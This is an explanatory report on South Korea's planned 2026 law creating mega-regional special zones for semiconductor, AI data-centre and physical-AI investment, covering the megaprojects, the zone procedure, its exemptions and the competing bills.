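# South Korea's planned law on special zones for AI and chip investment

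## The 2026 investment plan and the promise of a zone law

South Korea's government wants a law that would create special zones for advanced industry outside the Seoul region. Companies investing in a zone would get permits faster, face fewer rules and receive more public help than companies elsewhere. The zones would mainly serve three investment programmes that President Lee Jae Myung announced on 29 June 2026. These "three megaprojects" cover semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that operates machines such as robots, vehicles and factory equipment).

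On 10 August 2026 Lee chaired the second review meeting on the megaprojects and told officials to carry them out as soon as possible, using deregulation and other means. Lee said the country had to go beyond being speedy and "move with the speed of lightning", according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026). Lee also wanted all the administrative steps to run at the same time. The meetings were to take place every month, 문 (2026) reported on 9 August in *3대 메가 '속도전' 나선 李…10일 2차 민관합동 점검회의*. At the first, on 6 July, the government had picked a military airfield in the southwestern city of Gwangju as the site for the chip plants.

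After the August meeting, Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, told reporters that the government planned a special law for the megaproject zones that year. Kang said it would streamline licences, approvals and environmental impact assessments, and let the government quickly provide electricity and water, as well as transport, housing and schools for the workers. He also announced two bodies to advance the projects, which Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Takes Cautious Stance on 52-Hour Workweek Exemption* (2026) described. A council under the prime minister would settle working-level disputes between ministries, and a senior team in the Blue House, the presidential office, would handle larger problems. Kang left open the contested question of whether the law should exempt some researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week.

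### Introducing a law and enacting one

According to English reports, Kang said that the government "plans to enact" the law in 2026. Lawmakers have introduced bills but had not passed one by late November, so it matters whether Kang promised to introduce a bill or to enact the law. Korean uses *balui* (발의) for the first and *jejeong* (제정) for the second.

The Korean reports of the briefing use the second word, *jejeong*. In *규제 허물고 실탄 장전…3대 메가프로젝트, 올해부터 속도 낸다*, 최 (2026) wrote for the Electronic Times, a technology daily, that the government would "push for" *jejeong* within the year. 헤럴드경제's *메가특구법, 연내 제정·전담 조직 신설…주 52시간 예외 결론 유보* (2026) also pairs "push for" with *jejeong*. Both articles paraphrase Kang, so they cannot establish how firmly Kang spoke, but they do establish that the goal Kang described was a finished law.

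Other officials had already said as much. On 29 June the government said it would enact the law within the year in consultation with the National Assembly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mega Special Zone Special Act to Be Enacted Within the Year*. Two weeks later the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said, without the qualifier "push for", "We will enact the Mega-Zone Act within this year", as translated in Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026). By late August, the ruling Democratic Party of Korea (DPK) planned to propose the bill in September and have it enacted by the end of the year, according to Kong and Hwang's *Race to Develop Semiconductor and Military Airfield Projects* (2026).

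The first date had passed by the time a DPK member introduced the first bill on 20 October. By the count of 정 (2026), in *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다*, this was 113 days after the megaprojects were announced. The government could not guarantee the second date on its own, because only the National Assembly can pass a law. Until October officials spoke of a "mega zone" (메가특구), but the bills use 초광역특구, roughly "mega-regional zone", for a zone that stretches across several local governments.

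### The plan of 29 June

Lee presented the megaprojects at a televised briefing alongside the heads of Samsung and SK, the country's two big chipmaking groups. The industry ministry counts about 1,600 trillion won of investment (roughly $1.1 trillion at the August exchange rate), most of it private. According to 정's account of the ministry's breakdown, 896 trillion won would go to Honam in the southwest, 392 trillion to Chungcheong in the centre and 312 trillion to Yeongnam in the southeast.

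Half of the total, 800 trillion won, would go to four memory-chip plants in and around Gwangju, with Samsung Electronics and SK hynix each pledging 400 trillion won for two plants. That is more than the whole national budget for 2026, according to Caixin Global's *South Korea bets on chips and AI in sweeping industrial push* (2026). Chungcheong would get plants for high bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors) and for packaging (joining finished chips together and encasing them). Yeongnam would concentrate on materials, components and equipment.

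SK, the energy group GS, the internet company Naver and others plan to invest 550 trillion won in AI data centres. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an article on the presidential office's website, gives their combined capacity in the first phase as 8.4 gigawatts. All the data centres now running in South Korea have a combined capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts, according to *Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026), a brief by the consultancy Samil PwC. For physical AI, the government has mainly set targets rather than investment sums. It aims to have humanoid robots designed for particular industries on the market by 2028, put at least a thousand AI robots a year into factories, and establish a robot production base at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast.

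Other sources give different totals. Theresia gives 1,558 trillion won, and Financial News reported in July that the projects would attract about 957 trillion won of private money. Samil PwC got 1,461 trillion by adding up the main items in the government's announcement, and 4,755 trillion by adding up what Samsung and SK themselves announced. It warned that the second sum includes some older plans and overlaps with the government's figures. The industry ministry's 1,600 trillion has the advantage of a regional breakdown that adds up, but it can't be taken as an audited sum of new money.

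The plan equals a little over three-fifths of South Korea's 2024 economic output, which was about 2,550 trillion won. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about 6 per cent of that output each year. That is a great deal for a few corporate groups and a handful of sites, though far less than one might expect from the headline total.

### How long, and how firm?

According to Samil PwC, the government set no period for the programme as a whole, so the consultancy estimated "ten years or more" from the separate parts. Some of these parts have dates. The first data centres are to start running in stages from 2029, and SK intends to expand its share from 5 to 15 gigawatts by 2035, which would bring the total to 18.4 gigawatts.

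Kang wants the Gwangju chip plants finished within Lee's term, which ends in June 2030, Caixin Global reported. Samsung and SK hynix gave no date for spending the money or starting construction. This leaves them free to adjust their plans until the long-term market for memory chips is clearer, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK chip investment timelines leave room for adjustment*. The memory business is notoriously cyclical, and without a fixed date the companies can delay spending during a slump. The government does not expect to clear the airfield until the second half of 2028. If construction has to wait for that, Kang's target leaves less than two years to build the plants.

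Honam has the largest share of the money, but Chungcheong and Yeongnam are further along, and more can happen there soon. 헤럴드경제 reported that six companies, among them SK hynix, Samsung Electronics and Naver, would break ground or begin expanding plants in Chungcheong during 2026, on projects worth 246 trillion won. Eight companies, including Hyundai Motor, Hanwha and LG Innotek, would do the same in Yeongnam on projects worth 107 trillion won. These sums are the full value of the projects, not the amount the companies will spend this year. They make up more than three-fifths of the Chungcheong plan and about a third of the Yeongnam plan.

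Critics accused the government of strong-arming the conglomerates into their pledges to build support for Lee before the DPK's convention in August. Lee called this "an impossible story" and argued that South Korea was competing with the world and not with itself, The Korea Times reported in *Lee vows to turn Chungcheong region into center of AI-led innovation* (2026). Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung and SK said at the August meeting that they would do their utmost to meet their commitments in line with government support. In return, the companies expect power, water, land and permits, which the zone law is supposed to deliver.

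### Seoul and the rest of the country

Just over half of South Korea's people live in Seoul, the neighbouring port of Incheon and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi, on about an eighth of the country's land. The area produces about half of national output, and most large companies have their headquarters there. Young people move there for university and work, so many provincial towns are ageing and shrinking. Successive governments have tried to counter this, for example by moving ministries to the new city of Sejong in Chungcheong.

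The Lee government calls its version "five hubs and three special provinces" (5극 3특). According to Samil PwC, it aims to end the capital's dominance by reorganising the country into five mega-regions, each large enough to support its own industries, and three provinces with extra powers of self-government. The five hubs are the capital region, Chungcheong, the Gwangju and South Jeolla area, the Daegu and North Gyeongsang area, and the Busan, Ulsan and South Gyeongsang area. The special provinces are Jeju, Gangwon and North Jeolla. Honam therefore contains one hub and one special province, and Yeongnam contains two hubs. Zones that cross local boundaries fit this map better than older zones inside a single city or province.

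Lee has likewise described the megaprojects as a way to spread the sources of growth across the country. But of the 4,755 trillion won that Samil PwC attributes to Samsung and SK, about 2,630 trillion is for chip plants at Yongin and Pyeongtaek, both in Gyeonggi. The government also wants these plants built faster, with the last one in Samsung's Yongin complex finished seven years earlier than planned and the last one in SK hynix's twelve years earlier. The plan would therefore give South Korea a second centre of chipmaking while the first keeps growing, and the gap between Seoul and the provinces may narrow less than the figure of 1,600 trillion won would suggest.

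### Zones, permits and reviews

A *special zone* (특구) is an area where the law sets different rules from the rest of the country, usually to attract a certain kind of business. The Incheon Free Economic Zone, which dates from 2003, offers foreign investors tax relief and lighter regulation. Asia Business Daily reported that before 29 June officials had been discussing support for mega-regional zones in robotics, renewable energy, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles, and that Kim, the industry minister, then explained that the Samsung and SK hynix chip clusters would qualify too. This is one reason why the bills cover much more than AI.

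Much of what Kang promised concerns permits. A large factory in South Korea needs dozens of them, from different offices and under different laws. A *deemed permit* (인허가 의제) is one that counts as granted once the developer has obtained a related main approval. For example, when the authorities approve the development plan for an industrial complex, that approval can also count as the permit to build on farmland. The farmland office still gives its opinion during the main procedure, but the developer does not have to apply to it separately. South Korean law already uses deemed permits widely, so the debate about a new law is over how many more permits to treat this way and how long the consulted offices should have to respond.

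An *environmental impact assessment* (환경영향평가) is a study of a project's likely effects on its surroundings, which the developer must complete and discuss with the environment ministry before approval. For a chip plant, it would include the effect of wastewater on the river that receives it. On 6 July, Lee asked officials to sharply shorten these assessments and to run every procedure in parallel unless that was illegal, according to 문 (2026), in *李 "'3대 메가', 행정절차 지연 안돼…오직 속도전이 중요*.

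The *preliminary feasibility study* (예비타당성조사) is the government's cost-benefit test for large publicly funded projects, and a project that does badly in it usually gets no budget. Samsung does not need one for a factory it pays for itself, but the state may well need one for the railway or water main that serves the factory. 정 cites this test, together with slow permits, as a reason why public infrastructure is lagging behind private construction. Projects in sparsely populated regions have difficulty passing because fewer people will use them.

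A *regulatory sandbox* (규제 샌드박스) is temporary, conditional permission to try out a product or service that existing rules forbid or do not cover. In South Korea, for example, traffic law kept delivery robots off the pavement until a sandbox permit allowed a company to test them in Seoul. The government has promised an upgraded sandbox for the new zones.

None of this can change until the National Assembly acts. The government or a group of at least ten members may introduce a bill. The speaker refers it to a committee, which hears the sponsor's explanation, normally holds a public hearing if the law is entirely new, and then reviews and amends the text. A second committee, on legislation and judiciary, checks the wording and the fit with other laws. The bill then goes to a plenary session, where more than half of the 300 members must attend and a majority of those present must vote for it.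 If it passes, the president has fifteen days to promulgate it or send it back. 정 found in the Assembly's bill database that, as of 26 November, all five zone bills were still waiting to be referred to a committee.

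## What the zone bills would do

Park Sang-hyuk, a DPK lawmaker, introduced the first of the zone bills on 20 October 2026. The bill (지방주도성장을 위한 초광역권 전략산업특구 지정 및 운영에 관한 특별법안) is a special act on designating and running strategic industry zones that span several regions, to promote "local-led growth". It would create a legal framework for designating and supporting the zones, according to the law firm D&A's weekly legislation digest in The Korea Herald's *Virtual asset income tax delay* (2026). It would offer companies regulatory exemptions and financial, fiscal, administrative and tax support.

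The bill would set out a procedure for creating zones and a list of rules from which companies in them could be exempted. Neither would have any effect until somebody applied. Lee Un-ju, a vice-chair of the DPK's special committee on the zones, called the draft "a procedural law and a basic law" in September, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *당정, ‘메가특구법’ 연내 제정 시동…“노동규제 특례는 사회적 대타협* (2026). The outline then had five parts: designating and running the zones, exemptions, special sites for renewable energy, support for companies, and "supplementary measures" to accompany the exemptions.

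The plan for the zones predates the megaprojects they would now serve. On 15 April the government presented zones for four industries, not yet including chips, that would combine lighter rules with large-scale trials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Easing Regulations and Boosting Investment*. The DPK then campaigned on the idea in the local elections of 3 June, pledging that companies and local governments would design the zones and the central government would supply the exemptions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Announces 'Mega Special Zone' Pledge... "Top-Level Exemptions for Key Industries*. The procedure that officials described in October divides the work in the same way.

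### From a plan to a zone

Officials explained the procedure around a meeting that Lee chaired on 23 October. 김 (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, reported these steps:

1. Local governments and companies draw up a plan for the zone and apply.
2. The Regulatory Rationalization Committee (규제합리화위원회) reviews the exemptions they want. The president chairs this committee, which has led the government's deregulation since February.
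3. The presidential committee on regional development, or Local Era Committee (지방시대위원회), reviews the plan as a whole.
4. The prime minister approves it.
5. The trade and industry minister formally designates the zone.

The first review covers the rules, such as whether a company may safely build more densely or skip a separate permit. The second covers whether the plan makes sense for the region's economy. Officials gave no deadline for either review or for the prime minister's approval, although the law is meant to speed up investment.

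Letting a zone cross provincial boundaries is useful because a chip plant, its suppliers and its water source can easily be in different jurisdictions. It also requires several governors and mayors to agree on a plan before the central government sees it.

After the application, the central government makes every decision. South Korea's existing zones are often criticised for the same thing. *규제정책의 분권화 가능성에 관한 고찰* (임 and 이) found that existing schemes guarantee local governments only a formal part while the centre keeps the real power, and proposed transferring that power in three stages. The bills' procedure does not do this, despite "local-led growth" in their title. One reason is that most of the rules in question are national laws, which a province has no authority to waive.

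At a press conference on 10 November, one opponent of the law, Jin Young-jong of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said that it excluded residents, local governments and local councils (박, 2026, *기업엔 특혜 주는데, 주민 지키는 장치 없다" 정당·시민사회, 초광역특구법 일제 비판*). This is an overstatement for local governments, which help to write the plan and can make proposals, though they cannot decide. The complaint has more force for residents and councils, who have no role of their own in the five steps.

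### The chief operating officer

On 4 August the business daily Edaily (이데일리) reported a different proposal, under which the president would appoint a chief operating officer with power over permits. That officer could have decided matters that now go to many offices, each applying its own law.

The October procedure does not include a presidential appointee with power over permits. Committees review each zone, the prime minister approves it and a minister designates it. The government has probably dropped the post from its own version, since it would be odd to leave out such a prominent official when explaining who decides what. D&A's short summaries of the Park and Choi bills do not mention the post either, but the detailed articles of one of the five bills could still include it.

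Some of its work may have gone to the two bodies that are to settle disputes between ministries, which Kang announced six days after Edaily's report. They can press an office to decide quickly, but Kang did not say they could issue a permit in that office's place.

### When the first zones could start

The government wants at least one zone in each region in the first half of 2027. Lim Ki-keun, the minister for government policy coordination, gave this target at the October meeting and said the government would not sit idle until the law was ready, according to *국조실장 "내년 상반기 전국 권역별 초광역특구 지정* (이, 2026). Officials are already working on the enforcement decree, which fills in the details of an act, and consulting regions and companies. The government divides the country into five hubs and three special provinces, so one zone per region would mean seven zones if the capital region gets none.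 In August the government picked 25 "growth engines", the industries in which the regions are to specialise, and it intends to tie the zones to them.

South Korean laws that need a new decree often take effect six months after promulgation. If this one did the same, a law promulgated on the last day of 2026 would take effect at the end of June 2027. The preparatory work makes sense because the timetable is tight, but it cannot replace the law. 권 (2026) pointed out in *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요* that when any exemption starts depends on the National Assembly and then on the designation of a zone.

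### The menu of 320 exemptions

The law's main tool is a list of about 320 exemptions, which the government calls a menu. According to 김, no single South Korean law has ever contained as many. Local governments and companies include the exemptions they need in their plan, and the Regulatory Rationalization Committee reviews the choice. Common exemptions are open to a zone in any industry, while others apply to one industry, such as robots or biotechnology.

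Officials gave no expiry date for menu exemptions, so they would presumably last as long as the zone does. A company could choose exemptions from the menu but not change their terms, and could use them only inside a designated zone.

Four of the common exemptions matter to almost any company that wants to build.

The zones would make further use of deemed permits, which spare a company from filing separate applications. The technical standards behind each permit normally still apply. Kong and Hwang reported that the draft, as of August, also provided for combined processing of permits for power facilities.

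The exemption would shorten the environmental impact assessment, not abolish it. The October briefing gave no number of days, so the exemption's effect is hard to judge. It would also depend on whether the cut applies to the time officials take to answer or to the seasons over which a developer has to observe a river or a bird population.

*Higher building density.* South Korean law limits the share of a plot that buildings may cover and their total floor area relative to the plot's size. In an ordinary industrial district, the national limits are 70 per cent and 350 per cent, so a company with a plot of 10,000 square metres may cover up to 7,000 square metres and build up to 35,000 square metres of floor space. Higher limits would let it fit more production on the same land or buy less land for the same production.

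*Reserved housing.* Most new flats in South Korea go to buyers through a subscription system that ranks applicants or draws lots among them. An exemption from this system would reserve some homes for employees of the zone's companies. Without it, an engineer who moved from Seoul to Gwangju would have to apply like everyone else, and would probably rank behind people who have lived there for years. Unless builders put up more flats, each reserved home would leave one fewer for other applicants.

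The Park bill removes or eases rules in fields well beyond building, including rural land, transport, education, health care and housing supply, according to 박. 가원 (2026), a human rights campaigner, writes in a critical article, *300개 넘는 규제 특례 담은 초광역특구법이 초래할 재앙*, that one provision would let companies treat the names of hazardous chemicals as trade secrets.

The ruling party's bill would also loosen two limits on holding companies and their groups, according to *그땐 틀리고 지금은 맞는다?* (장, 2026). Under South Korean competition law, a holding company's "grandchild" (a subsidiary of its subsidiary) must normally hold all the shares of any subsidiary of its own (a "great-grandchild"). The bill would lower this to 50 per cent. It would also let holding companies engage in financial leasing, which the rule separating finance from industry now prevents.

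SK hynix is a grandchild company in the SK group. With these two changes, it could set up a company in which outside investors held up to half the shares. That company could raise money, build a chip plant and lease it to SK hynix, which would not have to pay the full cost upfront. Eleven labour and civic groups, including Jin's, called this a privilege for SK hynix alone. Other groups with the same structure could in principle use the provision too, but few have a project on this scale. Unlike the other measures, such as building permits, this provision concerns how a whole group finances itself rather than a particular place.

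### How many are new?

Sohn Dong-kyun, who heads regulatory coordination in the prime minister's office, said that the exemptions were basically "mostly new", that some added to existing ones, and that nobody had counted the overlap exactly. Sohn then said people should understand the law as containing every exemption the ministries were able to give, rather than think of the exemptions as new.

The two answers are somewhat inconsistent. If the government collected everything on offer, many of the 320 must already exist in some form. 김 sees the law as largely such a collection. South Korea has research and development zones for technology companies, regulation-free zones (규제자유특구) for testing new products, and opportunity development zones (기회발전특구) for companies that invest outside the capital. Each type of zone has its own law or ministry and its own exemptions.

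Putting the exemptions in one place could still help companies considerably. A company that needs the advantages of two kinds of zone now has to meet two sets of conditions, perhaps on the same piece of land. But this would only make the process more convenient, while the figure of 320 suggests a much larger change in the law. Measuring the change would require checking each exemption against existing laws, which the government says it has not done.

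In early September, the government designated the first two regulation-free zones that cross provincial boundaries and granted them 12 exemptions in total, according to a newsletter by the law firm 법무법인 세종 (2026). These exemptions, which give some idea of the present scale, cover trials in fields such as smart farming and self-steering ships. They are not directly comparable with the 320, which are exemptions companies could choose from rather than ones they have received. Not all of the 320 would suit every company, since a robot company, for example, has no use for an exemption on stem cells. Nobody can know before the first plans arrive which exemptions a typical zone would choose or how many of them the committee would accept.

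### Suspending a rule that is not on the menu

The list can't anticipate every rule that might obstruct a company, so the government proposes a "requested suspension" (수요응답형 규제유예), which it says would be the first of its kind in South Korea. A company or local government would apply, and the state would temporarily lift or ease the rule.

Officials did not say how long the "certain period" would be, whether an applicant could renew it, or what would happen to a factory that depended on the suspension when it ended. They also did not name the body that would decide. The Regulatory Rationalization Committee is the obvious candidate because it reviews the other exemptions, but it has held two full meetings in six months and would need to work faster if requests came in regularly. It is also unclear whether a suspension would cover only the company that asked for it, in which case a competitor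 next door would have to apply separately, or every company in the zone, in which case one request could suspend a rule across a large area.

The limits on requested suspensions deserve the most attention when the Assembly reviews the text. Lawmakers can read each of the 320 menu exemptions before they vote, but by allowing requested suspensions they would authorise exemptions they have not seen, possibly from laws they passed themselves. The constitution allows the Assembly to delegate rule-making to the government only within a specifically defined scope. A power to suspend rules on a particular subject, such as factory layout, would meet this requirement more easily than a power to suspend any rule. The "supplementary measures" in the September outline might include some limits, depending on the final articles.

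### A quicker sandbox

The zones would also have their own version of the regulatory sandbox. Under the laws that South Korea began to introduce in 2019, a company applies to the ministry responsible for its industry. It can ask for a quick answer on whether a rule applies to its product, a temporary permit if the law has a gap, or permission to run a trial if a rule forbids the product. A committee decides and usually attaches conditions, such as where the trial takes place, how many units the company uses and what insurance it carries. Trials have typically lasted up to two years, with one possible extension.

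김 reported that in a mega-regional zone the review would be shorter and the length of the trial more flexible. The government has not given figures for either. The rest of the system would apparently stay the same, so this is the smallest of the changes and the easiest to predict.

A company hindered by a rule could thus either apply for a sandbox trial or ask for the rule to be suspended. The sandbox suits a company that still has to show that its product is safe. It allows a limited experiment, and the results may later persuade the ministry to change the rule for everyone. A suspension would suit a company that is ready to do business and regards the rule itself as the obstacle. However, companies might ask for a suspension just because it comes with fewer conditions. To prevent this, the law or its decree would have to specify when an applicant must go through a trial first.

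### Measures that do not need the zone law

The October meeting covered much more than the zones, including changes that the zone bills would not make. The government wants to cut the time for developing a chip complex from more than ten years to five or less by running permits, land compensation and design at the same time. That plan depends on an amendment to the Industrial Sites Act (산업입지법), which has been before the Assembly since July. AI data centres have had their own special act since May.

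Other changes need no vote. A notice due in January 2027 would let chip plants store certain gases together if the gases do not react with each other. In October the government lowered the risk rating from medium to low for treatments that use a patient's own cultured immune cells, so that clinics can offer them without two to three years of clinical research. It also plans a certification scheme that would let companies sell self-driving vehicles to each other.

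If the zone law failed, a good part of the programme would still go ahead, though more slowly in some respects. 김 observed that many of the measures now under way are guidelines and notices, whereas most of those that require a change in the law have only a plan to draft the amendment by mid-2027.

### The five bills

On 21 October, a day after Park's bill, Choi Ki-sang, also of the DPK, introduced a version without the labour provisions, according to 이데일리's *與 최기상, '노동 특례' 뺀 초광역특구 법안 발의...특례 포함안 발의 하루만* (2026). Three more bills followed. 윤 (2026), in *'주52시간'에 가린 특구법 특례*, compared all five in the Assembly's bill database on 26 November.

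| Sponsor | Party | Introduced | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Sang-hyuk | DPK | 20 October | The only bill with the main labour provisions, including the working-hours exemption |
| Choi Ki-sang | DPK | 21 October | Same title as the Park bill, without the labour provisions |
| Ahn Ho-young | DPK | By 26 November | Without the main labour provisions |
| Yoon Joon-byeong | DPK | By 26 November | Without the main labour provisions |
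| Seo Wang-jin | Rebuilding Korea Party | By 26 November | Without the main labour provisions; the only bill from outside the DPK |

The bills have a lot in common. Each would, for instance, allow clinical trials in which patients take part remotely, and let the authorities designate medical institutions to treat foreigners. D&A's summary of the Choi bill, in The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026), describes the same kind of framework and mix of exemptions and incentives as its summary of the Park bill, and adds that the investment should go to high-tech industries outside the capital region.

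The DPK submitted two nearly identical bills to get around a disagreement, which let it start the process without choosing between them. The party had still not settled the labour provisions on the evening before Park introduced the bill, according to 서울신문's *與, ‘초광역특구법’ 20일 발의 추진…주 52시간 특례 막판 조율* (2026). The sponsors' committee roles fit this reading. Park is the DPK's lead member on the committee that oversees the prime minister's office and financial regulators, and Choi is its lead member on the committee for climate, energy, environment and labour, according to 라 (2026), in *김민석 "초광역특구법, 최우선 입법과제 추진*.

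The Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party to the left of the DPK, has members on both sides. Its floor leader, Kim Joon-hyung, joined the press conference on 10 November that called for the law to be withdrawn, while Seo has a zone bill before the Assembly. Kim said that more than 300 exemptions served the convenience of investors and far too little protected workers and residents. The party can consistently oppose the law and support a zone bill if it objects only to Park's version of the zones, but other groups at the event wanted the government to start again.

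None of the five bills is likely to become law as it stands. The DPK intends to have them reviewed together and to work out a final text in the Assembly; 박 (2026) reported this plan for the first two in *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*. When a committee does this, it normally sets the original bills aside and writes a single "committee alternative" from their contents. It can take the labour provisions from one bill, drop an exemption that appears in all five, or add the time limits that the government has so far left out.

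### A robot maker applies

Suppose a company in Daegu makes four-legged robots that inspect pipes and power lines. It wants to build a factory across the city boundary in North Gyeongsang Province and let its robots walk on public pavements between inspections. Suppose also that around the end of 2026 the Assembly passes a law close to the one the government has described.

The company first needs partners, so it takes its project to the city and the province, which are writing a plan for a robot zone with other manufacturers and parts suppliers. Its part of the plan describes the factory and lists the exemptions it wants from the menu. It chooses deemed permits, so that approval of the factory also covers the change in land use. It also asks for a higher limit on floor area, because it can afford only a 10,000-square-metre plot, and for reserved flats to attract engineers from Seoul. A shorter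 environmental impact assessment would be of little direct use to the company, because a factory needs a full assessment only from about 150,000 square metres. That exemption would help the developer of the surrounding industrial complex.

Pavements are a harder problem because South Korea allows outdoor robots on them only with a safety certificate, and the government is still creating the certification system for robots without wheels. The company can wait for the new system, ask for a sandbox trial on a few streets, or request a suspension of the certificate requirement. A cautious official would probably suggest the sandbox, since nobody yet has much experience with heavy four-legged robots walking among pedestrians.

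The city and the province then submit the plan. The Regulatory Rationalization Committee examines the exemptions and the Local Era Committee examines the plan, including whether robots belong among the region's growth engines. The prime minister approves, and the trade and industry minister designates the zone. This is due by the end of June 2027 under the government's timetable.

After the zone is designated, the company applies for approval of its factory. The office handling the application uses the higher limit on floor area and consults the other offices on the deemed permits. The company first benefits from an exemption at this stage, in the second half of 2027 if everything goes to plan. The pavement trial needs a separate decision and could come earlier or later.

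By then, new government guidelines may already have helped the company. South Korean safety rules generally require a fence around an industrial robot, which makes little sense for one designed to move around. The guidelines, which the government intends to publish in the first quarter of 2027, would set out when mobile industrial robots can operate without a fence. They would apply to the company's existing workshop in Daegu without involving a zone, plan or committee.

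## The case for the law: speed and growth outside Seoul

The robot maker in Daegu could get part of what it needs from government guidelines, without any zone. Supporters of the law therefore have to explain why the zones are worth having as well. Their argument is spread over many speeches and statements, but it comes down to four premises:

- Time decides the race in AI and chips, and South Korea has little of it to lose.
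- Rival countries approve and build faster, partly because their rules are lighter.
- Companies will not leave the Seoul region unless the state offers them unusually good terms.
- The terms on offer today are scattered among zones that belong to different ministries.

If all this is true, one law should include every exemption the state can grant, and the regions should choose the ones their industries need.

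### A race against time

President Lee has stressed the need for speed more than anyone. On 2 July he told senior aides that a country even half a step late would fall behind forever, according to the news site Pressian. The "speed of lightning" he demanded in August is a mild translation of *jeongyeokjeon* (전격전), the Korean word for blitzkrieg. He used it to mean something faster than the "speed war" the government had talked about until then. At the same meeting, he called the coming year a "golden time", The Korea Times reported. Koreans use this expression for the short period after an accident when rescuers can still save a life.

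Ahn Hong-sang, who heads semiconductor policy at the trade and industry ministry, said in October that competition in chips was becoming "a battle of time", according to 김.

The claim is most plausible for memory chips. A new generation of chips sells at its highest price while few companies can make it, and the early profits help pay for the next plant. If a company opens a plant two years late, its customers may have signed with competitors and prices may already be falling.

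It is an exaggeration to say that chipmakers who fall behind stay behind forever. Samsung entered the memory business in 1983, well behind American and Japanese companies, and led the world market about ten years later. Samsung and SK hynix have also set no dates for the Gwangju plants, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts.

The law is also behind the government's own schedule. In early August 2026 the government still planned to designate the first zone by the end of the year, according to 이데일리's *연내 메가특구법 제정·1호 특구 지정…'화이트칼라 이그젬션' 막바지 협의* (2026). It now aims for the first half of 2027. Lee's golden year ends that August, so most of it will be over before any company can use an exemption. Lee seems aware of this, and on 23 October he asked the Regulatory Rationalization Committee to make whatever changes it could before the law passed, Financial News reported.

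### Matching competitor countries

According to Pressian, Lee said on 10 August that the Honam chip cluster should proceed at least as fast as development in Kumamoto, the Japanese prefecture where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened a plant in 2024. The government says that developing a chip complex in South Korea takes more than ten years. A fair comparison would have to cover the same stages in both countries, since preparing a site takes much longer than building a plant on it.

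The government has made this kind of comparison a general principle. At the committee's first meeting, on 15 April, Lee said rules for advanced industries should be at "competitor-country level". In practice, officials look for rules that are stricter in South Korea than in rival countries and ease them to match. 김 reported that the October measures for chips, robots, data centres, self-driving vehicles and biotechnology all followed this principle.

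Some of the results are modest and sensible. Certain factories may process imported goods before paying customs duty on them. Those far from a port or airport will be able to ship their products first and declare them for export in transit. 권 reported that the government also intends to treat a whole chip complex as one customs area, so that each plant no longer has to renew its own licence every five to ten years.

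Business groups like the principle. Lee Jong-myung of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked lawmakers for a system that "does not lag behind competitor countries". The reasoning is that a chipmaker can choose between countries, so a rule that only South Korea imposes may lead it to build its plant abroad. The argument is weaker for a rule that protects people near the plant, because without it they would bear the harm regardless of what Japanese law allowed.

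The principle also does not specify which competitor to use for comparison. Japan, Taiwan, China and the United States each have some strict rules and some loose ones. If South Korea copied the loosest rule on every subject, it would have lighter regulation overall than any of them. Officials could avoid this by comparing whole procedures, including the inspections and penalties that follow a quick approval.

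Financial News' *President Lee* (2026) reported that in April President Lee favoured "negative regulation" for advanced industries, under which companies may do anything the law does not expressly forbid. The zone bills stop well short of that, since a company would have to apply for every exemption and every requested suspension.

### Which rules are supposed to stay

President Lee prefers to speak of "rationalising" rules rather than relaxing them. On 23 October he said the state should keep making and strengthening rules that protect people's lives, safety and property, or that keep society fair and transparent. He said it should quickly change rules that are outdated, block new technology or, as 문 quoted him, exist for officials' own convenience.

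An opinion article in the Electronic Times made the same case on 30 September. It argued that a building may meet many requirements for fire equipment and the equipment may still fail in a fire, so regulators should ask whether a rule works instead of how many rules there are. The planned change to gas storage at chip plants is a good example of what supporters want, because it would save space while preserving the rule's purpose.

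Many rules are harder to sort. An environmental impact assessment, for example, protects a river but also delays a factory. Safety rules are to become stronger, but for the environment Lee asked only for "careful consideration" so that reform does not fundamentally damage it, which leaves room for some damage. Lee's limit is a statement of policy and would bind a future government only if lawmakers wrote it into the law.

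### Getting companies to leave Seoul

Kim Min-seok, the DPK's leader, presents the law as an answer to "regional extinction" (지방 소멸), the Korean term for the decline of towns that lose their young people. On 21 October, Kim reportedly promised the regions infrastructure, bold regulatory changes and "exceptional" fiscal, financial and tax support. In September, Lim Ki-keun, the minister for government policy coordination, had also used the word "exceptional" to describe the exemptions that investing companies would receive.

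On this view, support has to be exceptional because the first company to move gives up the most. It leaves the engineers, suppliers, customers and universities of the Seoul region for a provincial city where it may have to bring its own. Once several large companies have moved, suppliers and workers have a reason to follow, and later arrivals need less help. DPK lawmaker Lee Un-ju argued in September that moving public institutions out of Seoul would have limited effect and that the regions needed "anchor firms", according to 헤럴드경제 미주판. She also wanted to relax rules on health care, education and local amenities so that workers would come with the companies.

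The government plans to provide funding as well as exemptions. The October package included a new subsidy for the regions' growth industries, regional investment by the state-backed National Growth Fund, and specialised colleges at the main provincial universities. Lee had already promised in July to support the projects with the unexpectedly high tax revenue from the chip boom, as 문 reported.

Lee also argued on 23 October that South Korea once grew faster by concentrating its scarce capital in the Seoul region and a few big companies, but that spreading opportunity and capital out is now more efficient. If that were true for each company, few would need exceptional terms to move. Spreading out can be more efficient and still require such terms only if the gains from moving go mostly to others. A company that stays near Seoul adds to everyone's rents and traffic but bears only a small part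 of that burden, so a subsidy or an exemption could correct its choice of site. Lee's own explanation for the slow pace of change was that those who benefit from concentration will resist it.

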